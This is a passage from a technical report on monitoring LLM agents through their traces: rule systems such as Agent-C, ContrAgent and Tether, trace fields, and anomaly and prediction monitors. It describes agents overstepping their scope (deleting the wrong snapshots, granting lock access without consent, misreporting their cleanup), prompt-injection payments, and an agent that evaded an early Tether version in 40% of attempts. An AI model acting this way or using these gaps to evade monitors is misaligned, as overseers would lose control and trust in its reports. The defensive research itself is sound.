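The improvement for GPT-4o was also larger than is typical. The median reduction in false alarms across 22 models was 8 percentage points, and the largest was 24. In a pool of 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not add any, because it flags only transfers that the general rule also flags.

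Kekatos and colleagues wrote a similar rule for emails, which flags a message only if its recipient never appeared in a contact field. In the office setting, this lowered the false alarm rate from 15.2% to 10.9% and the detection rate from 42.5% to 39.2%. Replacing both general rules with their precise versions reduced the share of harmless runs flagged by the full set of five rules from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection barely changed (69.9% to 69.4%). The gain is modest because many harmless runs also trigger one of the other rules. The payee rule also inevitably raises some false alarms, since it flags the first payment to any new supplier.

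The same method can catch overreach as well as attacks. In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five general rules flags the call, because no keyword matches the tool. A specific rule that requires consent before any permanent access flags the call, but would not if the owner had consented.

### Agent-C, AgentLTL and ContrAgent

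Kekatos and colleagues only replayed finished runs, but three other systems use written rules to intervene while the agent is working. Agent-C, from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), controls which calls the model can make. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a rule language that can block calls and score finished traces. ContrAgent, the automaton-based monitor from Xiao and colleagues, can also do both.

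| System | What a rule can use | When it checks | What follows a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Order of calls, arguments, earlier results, current data held by the tools | When the model has written a call but before it runs | The model has to write a different call |
| AgentLTL | Order, counts, arguments, results, "for every item" conditions, custom tests | Before a call, or on the finished trace | A warning, a block or the end of the run; a lower score on a finished trace |
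| ContrAgent | Order, counts, permissions, patterns in arguments, results and messages | Before a call, or on the finished trace | A block with an explanation, a safer call, or a question to a person |

Agent-C's most useful feature is its access to current data. One rule lets a shop's customer-service agent look up an order only if the agent has already identified the user by email and the order belongs to that user. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C queries the shop's database through a function that the developer supplies. The snapshot agent's operator could use the same feature to check each snapshot's age just before the agent deletes it. This would stop the overreaching run even if the agent had misread the list.

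ContrAgent can count calls, so its operator could write "at most one deletion". But this rule would also block the right response to a timeout, because the failed call has already used up the limit. To avoid this, the operator would also need to test the call's result, which ContrAgent allows. Its logic has no "for every object" condition like the one in the approval rule, so it is less suited to tracking separate approvals for many snapshots. However, it can check a set of rules for conflicts before anyone uses them, which is useful when several people write rules for the same agent.

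AgentLTL can apply a condition to every item that appears in a trace. For example, it can require that every file name in the agent's final answer also appear in some tool result. For the snapshot agent, a similar rule would catch a closing report that mentions a snapshot found in no tool result. An answer that mentions no names also passes, so the rule can't be used to distinguish a correct report from an empty one.

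A finished trace gets a compliance score between 0 and 1 from AgentLTL:

score = 1 − (total weight of broken rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

The operator chooses the weights, which can change which of two runs scores higher. Suppose the snapshot agent has three rules of equal weight: delete only old snapshots, save a report, and tell the database team. A run that deletes a recent snapshot but does everything else scores 0.67. A run that deletes the right snapshots but omits the report and the message scores 0.33, although it did far less damage. If the deletion rule has a weight of 8 and the others have a weight of 1, the scores become 0.2 and 0.8. The average is useful for comparing agents, but an operator who wants an alarm for wrong deletions should flag any breach of the deletion rule directly.

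### What happens after a refusal

The three systems also differ in how they help the agent continue. If the model's internal probabilities are available, Agent-C discards the forbidden call and has the model generate another from the same point. It asks commercial models that don't expose these probabilities for a whole new call. If no permitted call appears after several attempts, the agent receives an error message. ContrAgent's explanations can include the missing step, such as checking the refund policy before issuing a refund.

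Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to rule violations on seven models. In the mild version, the system blocks a forbidden call and warns the agent, but lets the same call through if the agent repeats it. In the strict version, it ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The mild version raised the average compliance score of five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered the score of the other two, which had started with high scores. The strict version, which takes away the agent's chance to correct itself when it ends a run, left three models below their unaided score (the paper's text says it was the worst setting for four, but its table shows three).

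However, the mild version would be a poor choice for deletions. An agent whose mistake is repeating `delete_snapshot("oldest")` could repeat it after the warning, and the second attempt would succeed. Elkoussy and Perez found that models rarely retried blocked calls, but they tested only tools that did arithmetic on whole numbers. A model may behave differently when a real deletion seems to have failed.

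Elkoussy and Perez point out that ending a run can also do harm. If an agent deletes an old backup to make room for a new one and the monitor stops it between the two steps, the company has no backup. For procedures like this, the operator should check the whole plan before the first destructive call, or require the agent to make the new backup first.

### How well the three systems worked

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and added 34 tasks in which the user tries to get the agent to break the rules. With Agent-C, no run broke a rule and no harmful request succeeded. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 29% of the harmful shop requests and GPT-5 about 4%. Agent-C refuses every call that breaks a written rule, so it would score 100% on compliance even with rules that made the agent useless.

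The share of tasks the agent still completed is therefore more informative. Agent-C raised the share of ordinary shop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed within the rules from 76.5% to 80.5%. For Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, the share rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. Part of this gain comes from counting a task completed by breaking a rule as a failure. The checks also lengthened the average Qwen3-32B task from 333 seconds to 480.

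ContrAgent's live test used 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service settings, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Some tasks were permitted under the written procedure and others were forbidden:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Another language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
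| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The two methods that relied on a language model to apply the procedure blocked far too much. With a weaker model as the agent, the prompt method blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, because its decisions do not depend on the agent's model. Two of the three researchers who made the comparison work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so they have an interest in the result.

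ContrAgent did less well on a replay of older recordings from the same benchmark. Its rules caught about 75% of the unsafe runs across 23 models, with false-alarm rates below 1% for 19 of the models. Xiao and colleagues attributed almost all the misses to gaps in the rules, because correcting the most important reading of the trace raised detection by only 0.3 percentage points. Written rules can define harmful patterns precisely, but someone has to think of each pattern first.

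A broken rule also doesn't always indicate harm. Xiao and colleagues checked runs from another customer-service benchmark against its written policies. In 97% to 99% of its successful runs, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. A monitor with this rule would flag nearly every run, though few customers would notice the violation. In another case, a model often acted on a customer's account before looking up the data usage, which seems a better reason for an alert. Operators should therefore test each rule on ordinary runs and drop any that fire constantly without revealing harm.

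### Why the requested scope matters so much

Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo, and comparing their results with those of the five general rules supports the same lesson as the deletion example. ContrAgent's rules lowered the share of successful attacks across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%, stopping about 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Kekatos and colleagues detected almost the same share, 70.1%, with GPT-4o. But ContrAgent's false-positive rate was 0.8%, against 29.3% for the general rules. The two studies count false alarms somewhat differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

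The main difference is that ContrAgent's rules used each task's legitimate targets. If the user's task was to pay a particular supplier, the rules allowed a payment to that supplier and treated other account numbers from emails as suspicious. Xiao and colleagues took these targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which list the changes a correct run should make. No such solution exists in everyday use, so an operator would have to work out the targets from the user's request and would sometimes get them wrong. The 0.8% is therefore better read as what rules can achieve when the requested scope is known. A second version of the rules, derived from the recorded attacks, did even better, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks and describe the result only as a diagnostic.

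The results on R-Judge differ even more. Kekatos and colleagues detected 23.6% of the unsafe records and argued that most of the rest could not be detected by any rule about the structure of a trace. ContrAgent detected 87.0%, and its reported precision implies about 8 false alarms among the 270 safe records, or 3%. Xiao and colleagues built their rules from R-Judge's list of risks, and ContrAgent can also search messages for patterns of words. Kekatos and colleagues thus appear to have underestimated what written rules can do. But a company would be unwise to expect 87% on its own traces, for which nobody has supplied a list of risks in advance.

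## What a trace must record

A written rule can only use what is in the trace. The AgentDojo replay showed that an approval rule raises an alarm at every risky action if the trace doesn't record approvals. Other gaps prevent a rule from ever raising an alarm. For example, if the snapshot agent's log leaves out messages, a rule against deleting anything after the agent has reported the cleanup as finished can't fire. An operator soon notices constant false alarms, but a rule that can't fire looks the same as one that nobody has broken. To catch this problem, operators can, for each rule, replay a run that breaks it and confirm that the alarm goes off.

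### What three benchmarks leave out

Kekatos and colleagues checked how often the three collections they replayed contain the information that rules about earlier events need.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
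| Structured record of the system's state | None | None | None |
| Label for whether an action is reversible | None | None | None |

The first row amounts to eight approvals in nearly 8,000 records. These collections were built to measure whether attacks succeed, which doesn't require any of this information. But the gaps mean the collections can't show how well an approval rule or a time limit would work.

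AgentDojo runs cannot contain approvals, because an approval has to come after the agent proposes an action. Each run has exactly one user message, which states the task, and the agent then works alone. STAC averages 2.6 user messages per chain, so approvals are possible there. When Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages instead of the tool names, they found words of permission in 14.5% of chains, or 8.1% with a stricter search. However, only 3 of the 483 chains (0.6%) had permission before the harmful step, the only point where it could have affected the decision.

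The same search gave a very different result on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, where agents are told to get the user's confirmation before they change anything and users send about seven messages per run. Of 1,980 recorded runs, 1,039 (52.5%) contain explicit permission from the user before the change. In all 1,039, the user was answering a message in which the agent had made no tool call, so the permission was probably a reply to a proposal. The share was between 46% and 66% for both kinds of business and both models in the recordings.

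Approvals are therefore not especially hard to record if someone is there to give them. The 52.5% also understates how often agents asked, because only 88.7% of the runs contain a change, and about 59% of those have a recognised permission. In the rest, either the agent skipped the confirmation or the user worded it in a way the search missed. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't provide a detection rate. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that the most useful new benchmark would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

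The snapshot agent's weekly run resembles an AgentDojo task, with one instruction and no user present afterwards. An approval field in its log would stay empty unless the operator also turned on approval prompts for `delete_snapshot` or treated the list of old snapshots as the approval.

### Twelve fields and the rules they allow

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event in a trace. The table pairs each field with a rule that it makes possible, and most of these rules are for the snapshot agent.

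| Field | What it records | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | When the event happened | Delete a snapshot only within 24 hours of its approval |
| `actor` | Who or what acted | Accept approvals only from a person |
| `tool` | The name of the tool | Call `list_snapshots` before `delete_snapshot` |
| `action` | The kind of action | Require approval for anything destructive, whatever the tool's name |
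| `object` | What the action affected | Require an approval for that same snapshot |
| `recipient` | Who received a message, file or payment | Send reports only to the database team |
| `source` | Where a value came from | Delete only names that `list_snapshots` returned |
| `approval_id` | Which approval covers the call | Use each approval only once |
| `session_id` | Which run the event belongs to | Pay only people who were known before this run |
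| `state_before` | The state just before the call | Never delete the last remaining snapshot |
| `state_after` | The state just after the call | Raise an alarm if one call removed two snapshots |
| `trust_domain` | Whether the content came from a trusted system | Never take a payee from the text of an email |

These fields would fix several weaknesses in the earlier examples. With `state_after`, the monitor can check whether a snapshot is gone after a timeout, so the call's deletion score can be 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. If `object` holds the name of the snapshot the call actually deleted, one approval for "oldest" no longer covers repeated deletions. In the STAC chain where the agent called `confirm_for_deletion` itself, `actor` would show that no person had given approval.

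The list still has no field for whether an action is reversible, although the audit looked for that. It also has no field for the amount of a payment, although Kekatos and colleagues argue that an approval should cover one payee and one amount.

They consider the fields easy to record, because the program around the agent has all the information when it makes the call. This is true of the time and the tool name, but it seems optimistic for some other fields. To fill in the two state fields, the program may have to query the database before and after every call. The `source` field is even harder to fill in, because a language model can take an account number from anything it has read, and its tool call doesn't include the number's source. The program has to search earlier results for the same value, and it may find it in several places, or in none if the model has changed the format.

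There is also little evidence yet on how much most of the fields would help. Kekatos and colleagues tried to measure this on AgentDojo's banking runs by adding fields step by step. Recording the payee reduced false alarms, as described earlier. They could not test approvals or times because none of the 1,545 runs contained either.

A filled-in field can also be wrong, because an attacker can forge content in a trace. Kekatos and colleagues closed the weakness they tested, without any loss of detection, by trusting only values returned by a lookup that the agent had issued. On ordinary traces, the rule gave the same results with and without this protection, so an operator who tests only with harmless runs can't tell whether a provenance rule is safe. An agent with access to the machine might also alter or delete its own log, even by accident during a cleanup, so the surrounding program should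 write the log where the agent can't change it.

### Why shell commands are the hard case

Unlike a call to `delete_snapshot`, a shell command often doesn't show the action or the object. If an agent runs `python cleanup.py`, the trace contains the tool name and the command, but the script might delete a thousand files or upload a database. Even a command without a script can be hard to read, because the shell may fill in file names and variables only when the command runs. In these cases, the `action`, `object` and `recipient` fields have to come from what the command does.

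An operator could run the command and watch, but by then a harmful command has already done its damage. Tether, which Sistla and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, gets around this by running each command on a trial basis:

1. **Run the command in a disposable copy.** The command sees the machine's files as usual, but any changes go to a temporary layer. A local proxy, a program that sits between the command and the network, holds back outgoing requests.
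2. **Observe its system calls.** Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to open a file, read it, write to it or connect to another machine. A script has to make these calls too, whatever its text looks like.
3. **Infer what the command did.** Tether reduces the system calls to eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy, delete and upload. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether records a copy. If it reads a file and then sends data over the network, Tether records an upload.
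4. **Check the actions and update the labels.** Every file has a sensitivity label, and the policy decides from the labels whether to allow each action. A permitted copy passes the label of the original to the new file. A refused action changes no labels.
5. **Commit or discard.** If the policy allows everything, Tether applies the file changes to the real machine. Otherwise it throws the temporary layer away.

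The proxy decides on each network request as it arrives, based on the actions seen so far. If a command sends a permitted request and then does something forbidden, Tether can discard the file changes but can't take back the request.

In step 3, if a script reads one file and then writes to another, Tether deliberately treats the second file as a copy of the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated. System calls don't show what a program did with the data between the read and the write, so a less cautious rule would miss some real copies.

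### The same upload, allowed and then refused

The earlier example of the status report and the confidential server inventory shows how the labels work. At the start, `servers.csv` is labeled "sensitive" and `report.txt` is labeled "public". The policy allows uploads to GitHub only from public files.

| Command | Main system calls | Inferred action | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
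| Upload `report.txt` | Open, read, connect, send | Upload from `report.txt` to GitHub | Public | Commit |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Open, read, write | Copy from `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Sensitive | Commit |
| Upload `report.txt` | Open, read, connect, send | Upload from `report.txt` to GitHub | Sensitive | Discard |

The first and third commands make the same system calls and lead to the same inferred action. Tether refuses the third because the copy changed the file's label. It allows the copy because the inventory has not left the machine.

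Tether also keeps a label for the agent, which covers everything the agent has read. When a command prints a file to the screen, the text enters the agent's context, and the agent could repeat it in anything it writes later. The agent's label therefore rises to match the file's. Copying a file directly doesn't raise the agent's label, because the agent never sees the contents. In a fuller version of the policy, the upload rule checks both the file's label and the agent's. If the agent had displayed the inventory instead of copying it, Tether would block the upload of even the original public report.

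This method suits leaks and changes to local files better than deletions on a remote service. If the snapshot agent used a shell command to delete a snapshot held by a cloud provider, Tether would infer that the agent had sent data to the provider's address. It would infer the same action from a request to list snapshots. The proxy records the contents of unencrypted requests, so a developer could add an action for remote deletion, but the published set of actions doesn't include one.

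### What "in-scope" leaves out

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded coding-agent runs from two collections. MonitoringBenchHonest contains system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena contains software engineering tasks on simulated production systems. In both, some runs include a harmful side task in addition to the ordinary task.

| Collection | In-scope attacks blocked | Harmless in-scope runs flagged |
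|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 false alarms, 57 are arguably reasonable, because an operator might want to know about them. In 50 of these, the agent edited a protected system file that the task had not mentioned, for example while installing software. In the other 7, it contacted an outside address that the task had not declared. The remaining 17 false alarms came from reads of confidential files, for example in the disk-wide searches described earlier.

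The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because a run is in scope only if Tether can observe and model everything the agent did. Sistla and colleagues left out several kinds of run:

- runs that needed outside services the researchers could not imitate, or that they could not replay to the end;
- runs with background processes, which continue after the command has finished and the tracing has stopped;
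- runs that used a database, where Tether sees a connection but not which records the agent read or changed;
- runs in which the harm lies in the content, such as malicious code added to a file that the agent was allowed to edit.

The third and fourth groups include a lot of ordinary work, much of which would matter to a company. An agent that deletes the wrong customer records from a database would be out of scope.

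Sistla and colleagues left some replayable runs out of their main test. In MonitoringBenchHonest, 28.2% need a judgement about content and another 36.3% use background processes or databases. In LinuxArena, the figures are 22.1% and 71.5%. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all replayable runs or only of those left out. If they are shares of all replayable runs, at most 35.5% of the replayable runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% of those in LinuxArena are in scope.

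Tether can still stop runs that use background processes or databases by forbidding both. This prevents an agent from using them to avoid the monitor, but it also blocks harmless uses, which the false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0% don't count. For an agent that needs a database, the operator would have to allow connections that Tether can't inspect, or have a person confirm them.

The false-alarm rates may also be too low because the researchers refined their policy by running it on benchmark traces until it met their safety requirements without blocking too much harmless work. They also used each task's description to set its labels and permitted addresses. A company would have to do the same for its own tasks, and a policy not tuned to them would probably raise more alarms.

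On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode, which relies on a language model, blocked 91.6% of attacks and flagged 9.7% of harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy, it blocked 89.2% of attacks and flagged 3.5% of harmless runs. It missed attacks inside scripts because it had access to the command but not its effects, which supports observing system calls. But the comparison favours Tether, since the researchers had selected runs that Tether could model. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy also had a lower false-alarm rate than Tether, 1.7% against 5.0%.

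Tether's record had gaps at first. When the researchers had another agent try to get around an early version, the agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether didn't detect some ways of linking files. After they fixed these faults, the rate fell to zero. The test covered only ten tasks and only in-scope actions, so it doesn't rule out further gaps. Tether would also need faster tracing for production use, since the current method slowed the experiments. And it would need a way to read encrypted web traffic from real services, because it could do so only for simulated ones.

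### What OpenTelemetry records

Most operators will not build their own trace format. They can use OpenTelemetry's conventions, which give software from different companies common names for the same information. The basic unit is a span, which records one operation and its start and end times, so production traces in this format already have the timestamps that the benchmarks lack.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes for software that uses language models. Four of the twelve fields have a fairly close match:

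- `timestamp` matches the times on each span;
- `tool` matches the tool's name;
- `session_id` matches the conversation's identifier;
- `actor` partly matches the agent's identifier and version, which don't cover a person who approves a call.

An action's object and recipient usually appear only in the call's arguments. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has no attribute for an approval, the origin of a value, the state before and after a call, or whether the action is reversible. It does include an error type, such as "timeout", for a failed operation, so a monitor could score a deletion that timed out differently from one that succeeded.

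TinyFish, in a commentary on the conventions, notes that an auditor can learn from the attributes which software ran, but not who authorised the agent, under what limits, or whether it kept to them. Developers can add their own attributes for this, but other companies' monitoring tools won't recognise them.

The default settings are a more immediate problem. Without the optional arguments and results, a trace contains neither the payee of a transfer nor the account numbers a lookup returned, so the payee rule can't work. The documents an agent retrieves from a search system and the model's input and output messages are also optional.

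The conventions are also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Greptime (2026) lists changes in each of the last five versions before the move. One change replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Existing software is supposed to keep using the old names unless its user opts into the new ones, so two agents in the same company may record the same fact under different names.

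A rule written for the new name won't match an older trace, so it may raise constant alarms or none at all. An operator can prevent this by translating all traces into one set of names before applying any rules. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, documents a way to do this. It also notes that Claude Code already records the conversation, the model and the tool name under the standard names, so a company that uses Claude Code has part of this work done.

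### Storage and privacy

Full traces can take up far more space than the work they describe, partly because a model receives the whole conversation again at every step. If each step of a run adds 1,000 tokens and the trace stores each step once, a run of 50 steps comes to 50,000 tokens, or roughly 200 kilobytes of English text. If the trace stores the model's full input at every step, the total is 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens, or about 5 megabytes, and almost all of it is repetition. Storing each message and result once, with an identifier that later steps can refer to, avoids this repetition.

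OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten or filter long messages, but this can make a rule give wrong results without warning. Suppose the log keeps only the first 20 names from a call to `list_snapshots`. If the agent correctly deletes the 25th snapshot, a rule that permits deleting only snapshots named in the log raises a false alarm. The software should therefore extract the names before shortening the text.

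Privacy is probably the stronger reason not to keep everything. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain users' personal data. A trace store also brings together material such as emails, customer records and bank transactions from systems that normally have separate access controls. Anyone who can read the traces may be able to read all of it. If the monitor also decrypts web traffic, the store may contain passwords.

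Many sequence rules don't need the full text. The payee rule only checks whether the account number in a transfer matches one from an earlier lookup. The program can replace each number with a keyed hash, a code computed from the number and a secret key. Equal numbers give equal codes, so the rule still works, but someone who reads the log without the key can't recover the numbers. A hash without a key would be weaker, because an attacker could compute the codes for likely account numbers and compare them with those in the log.

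Judging content requires the full text, not just codes. A person or language model needs the words of the snapshot agent's closing report to decide whether it was truthful, and an investigator needs the text of old runs to test a new rule on them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short fields for months and the full text for a few weeks, with access limited to a few people. The operator can keep the text of flagged runs for longer, and should also keep a random sample of unflagged runs, because some may contain a kind of harm that no rule covers yet.

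## Scoring a trace with a learned model

Written rules catch only the patterns that someone has thought of. A learned model takes its patterns from recorded runs and can produce two kinds of score. An anomaly score measures how unusual a run is compared with runs that the operator considers harmless. A judge's score estimates the probability that the run went wrong.

Whether a run is unusual and whether it is correct are separate questions. If a user asks an agent that manages snapshots to delete thirty of them at once, the run is unusual but correct. If the agent confuses the test database with the live one every week, its runs are wrong but look ordinary.

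### Learning normal behaviour from system calls

Anomaly scores for sequences of calls come from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that tries to notice break-ins. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the system calls made in normal operation by `sendmail`, a Unix email delivery program with several known exploits. They then checked new recordings for combinations of calls that had never appeared in the normal ones.

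The method slides a short window along a normal recording and stores in a database which calls follow which, and at what distance. Suppose the window covers four calls and the normal recording is "open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close". If a new recording differs only in having "open" instead of "mmap" as its fourth call, then 4 of its 18 pairs of calls are missing from the database, so it scores 22%.

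The researchers built the database for `sendmail` from 112 test messages that covered as many normal uses as possible. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs. With a window of six calls, the scores were:

| Behaviour of `sendmail` | Pairs missing from the database |
|---|---|
| Normal mail | 0% |
| Successful attacks | 0.3% to 4.2% |
| Failed attacks | 0.4% and 1.7% |
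| Two accounts forwarding mail to each other in a loop | 1.8% |

The forwarding loop, a configuration mistake, scored higher than two of the successful attacks. A high score therefore shows that something unusual happened but doesn't measure the harm it did. The researchers kept adding new pairs to the database until normal messages produced no mismatches, so the 0% for normal mail isn't a false-alarm rate. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour from live use as well (*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, 1998).

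Forrest and colleagues argue that the method works because a program's code rarely changes and makes its system calls at fixed places. An agent has no such code, and it may do the same task in a different order each time. A database of permitted pairs would either flag many harmless runs or grow until it permitted almost everything. Recording how often one call follows another makes more sense, and Forrest and colleagues suggested this as a next step.

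### A transition model for the snapshot agent

A transition model gives the probability of each call based only on the call before it. Suppose the snapshot agent answers requests from users, and the operator has collected many harmless runs. Most users only want to see the list, so a listing leads to a deletion 20% of the time. The runs contain 200 deletions. The next call was a report 140 times, another listing 58 times and another deletion twice. This gives three of the model's probabilities:

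- P(list to delete) = 0.2
- P(delete to report) = 0.7
- P(delete to delete) = 0.01

The surprisal of a transition with probability P is −log₂ P bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. A run's anomaly score is the average surprisal of its transitions.

| Run | Cost of each transition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| List, delete, report | 2.3 + 0.5 | 1.4 bits |
| List, delete, delete, delete | 2.3 + 6.6 + 6.6 | 5.2 bits |

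A threshold of 3 bits would separate these two runs. The score already reaches 4.5 bits when the agent requests the second deletion, so an inline check could stop that call. To choose a threshold, the operator can score harmless runs that the model was not trained on and pick the value that only 1% of them exceed. This sets the false-alarm rate for similar runs, but it doesn't control the detection rate.

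However, rare behaviour is often legitimate. If a user asks for three deletions, the correct run also scores 5.2 bits. Like the written detector, the transition model needs the requested scope to avoid flagging legitimate runs. The operator could train separate models for requests to delete one snapshot and requests to delete several.

The opposite problem is that a common fault looks normal. If the agent lists the live database instead of the test database, deletes one snapshot and saves a report, the run scores only 1.4 bits. The operator can treat deletions in the two databases as different events, which makes the mistake visible if it is rare. But if the agent often made this mistake in the training runs, the model has learned to treat it as normal, so someone has to check at least a sample of those runs before training.

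A third difficulty is that the average over a long run can hide one bad call. In a run of 50 transitions that normally score 1 bit each, an extra deletion at 6.6 bits raises the average only from 1.0 to 1.1. The operator should also track the highest score of any single transition or short stretch of calls.

The model also needs a probability for transitions that never occurred in the training runs, which would otherwise have a probability of zero and an infinite score. A common solution is to count every possible transition one extra time. The agent has four tools and can also stop, so five things can follow a deletion. If none of the 200 deletions in the training runs led directly to a message, that transition gets a probability of 1/(200 + 5), or about 0.005, and a score of 7.7 bits.

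This matters whenever the operator updates the agent's language model. Suppose the new version messages the team before saving the report. Every run that does this contains a transition that scores 7.7 bits, although the agent's work is as good as before. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that they had not accounted for changes in normal behaviour over time. The operator can run the new version on test tasks, check the results and retrain the monitor before release. Retraining automatically on all recent runs would be easier, but the monitor could gradually learn to treat a growing fault as normal.

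### An automaton learned from harmless runs

A stricter approach blocks any sequence that doesn't fit the harmless runs. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes a firewall that turns verified harmless tool calls into a finite automaton. The automaton specifies which calls may follow in each state and what limits their arguments must meet. All the learning happens in advance, so at run time the firewall only looks up the next state, which takes 2.2 milliseconds per call.

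Dang tested it on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. On average, 5.6% of attacks succeeded across five scenarios. In the three scenarios with a structured workflow, 2.2% succeeded, compared with 12.8% for a scanner that examined each call separately. If both averages weight scenarios equally, about 10.7% of attacks succeeded in the other two. This fits the argument about fixed code, since the method works best when the agent follows a set procedure.

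The firewall also caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail. That may be acceptable for a weekly cleanup that someone can repeat, but it would be a nuisance for an agent that handles thousands of requests a day. An agent with more varied work would probably fail more often.

In a further test with synthetic attacks, Dang's software spliced data theft into normal sequences 1,000 times, and only 14 of the results matched a permitted path through the automaton. The limits on arguments stopped all 14, but with so few cases, the true rate at which such attacks get past the limits could be as high as 23%. Attackers who replaced words with synonyms evaded the limits 18% of the time. Dang concludes that sensitive arguments need a list of exact permitted values, so the learned automaton works best alongside a static allow-list.

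*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) also builds finite automata from good runs alone and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. Building one takes milliseconds, so an operator could build a new one after each model update, though collecting and checking enough good runs would take much longer.

### Comparing a run with its task

Neither the transition model nor the automaton considers what the user asked for. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, includes the task in the anomaly score. The system converts the task and each step of the run into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. It then makes two comparisons:

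1. **Does the run fit the task?** A neural network condenses the run into 128 numbers and the task into another 128. Training moves each task close to its own run and away from other runs, so a large distance suggests that the agent did something else.
2. **Does the sequence make sense?** A recurrent autoencoder reads the steps in order, condenses them and tries to reconstruct them. It has practised only on good runs, so it should make larger errors on a strange sequence.

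Advani trained the system on 5,752 good runs. GPT-5 created the test faults by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into good runs, such as searching for new apps during a task about a phone contract. The system detected 91% of the faults, and 94% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply about 50 false alarms among 1,000 good runs, or 5%. The false-alarm rate was nearly 10% for runs written as plain-language commands and about 4% for those written as structured tool calls.

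Both comparisons contributed to the result. The full system scored 0.92 in validation on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Using only the comparison with the task gave 0.82, and using only reconstruction gave 0.75. Standard anomaly detectors that averaged the embeddings of all the steps scored at most 0.69 in the main test, since one bad step changes an average very little.

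However, an unrelated step is much easier to notice than the deletion of a similar snapshot with the wrong name. The inserted steps also made the faulty runs longer, which may have made them easier to detect, because the autoencoder makes larger errors on long sequences even when they are valid. Advani found that F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten.

The system also detected 86% of faulty runs in a security benchmark and 92% in Who&When, a set of recorded failures of multi-agent systems. Neither collection includes normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. These results show that the system can flag faults that GPT-5 did not generate, but not that it can distinguish faulty runs from normal ones.

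### Predicting a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a transition model to predict whether an agent will stay safe, whereas an anomaly score measures how unusual its past actions are. An expert first defines which states are unsafe and which facts about the situation matter, such as whether a stove is on. The software records how the agent moves between states, then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. If the probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard intervenes.

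The snapshot agent shows how this calculation works. Suppose a user asked for one deletion and the agent has just made it. The unsafe event is a second deletion. Using the earlier probabilities, the agent deletes again immediately with probability 0.01 and lists the snapshots again with probability 0.29. After that listing, it deletes another snapshot with probability 0.2 and otherwise finishes safely. The probability of staying safe is therefore:

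1 − (0.01 + 0.29 × 0.2) = 0.932

If the agent lists the snapshots again, the probability drops to 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would respond at that point, before the agent requested another deletion. The agent might only be checking its work, so reminding it that the task is complete would be better than ending the run.

Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on simulated cars controlled by Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. They learned each model from only 30 recorded drives, too few for the method's formal accuracy guarantee. ProbGuard still warned before every violation in the seven scenarios they report. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, the warning came up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but only 0.01 seconds ahead in one scenario. Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning.

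The second test used GPT-4o-mini as a household agent in a simulated home. When ProbGuard added a warning to the agent's prompt, unsafe behaviour fell by 65%, but the agent completed only 80% as many tasks as without the monitor. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks. Lost tasks are a better measure of the monitor's harm to useful work here than false alarms, because an unnecessary warning can also lead the agent to abandon harmless work.

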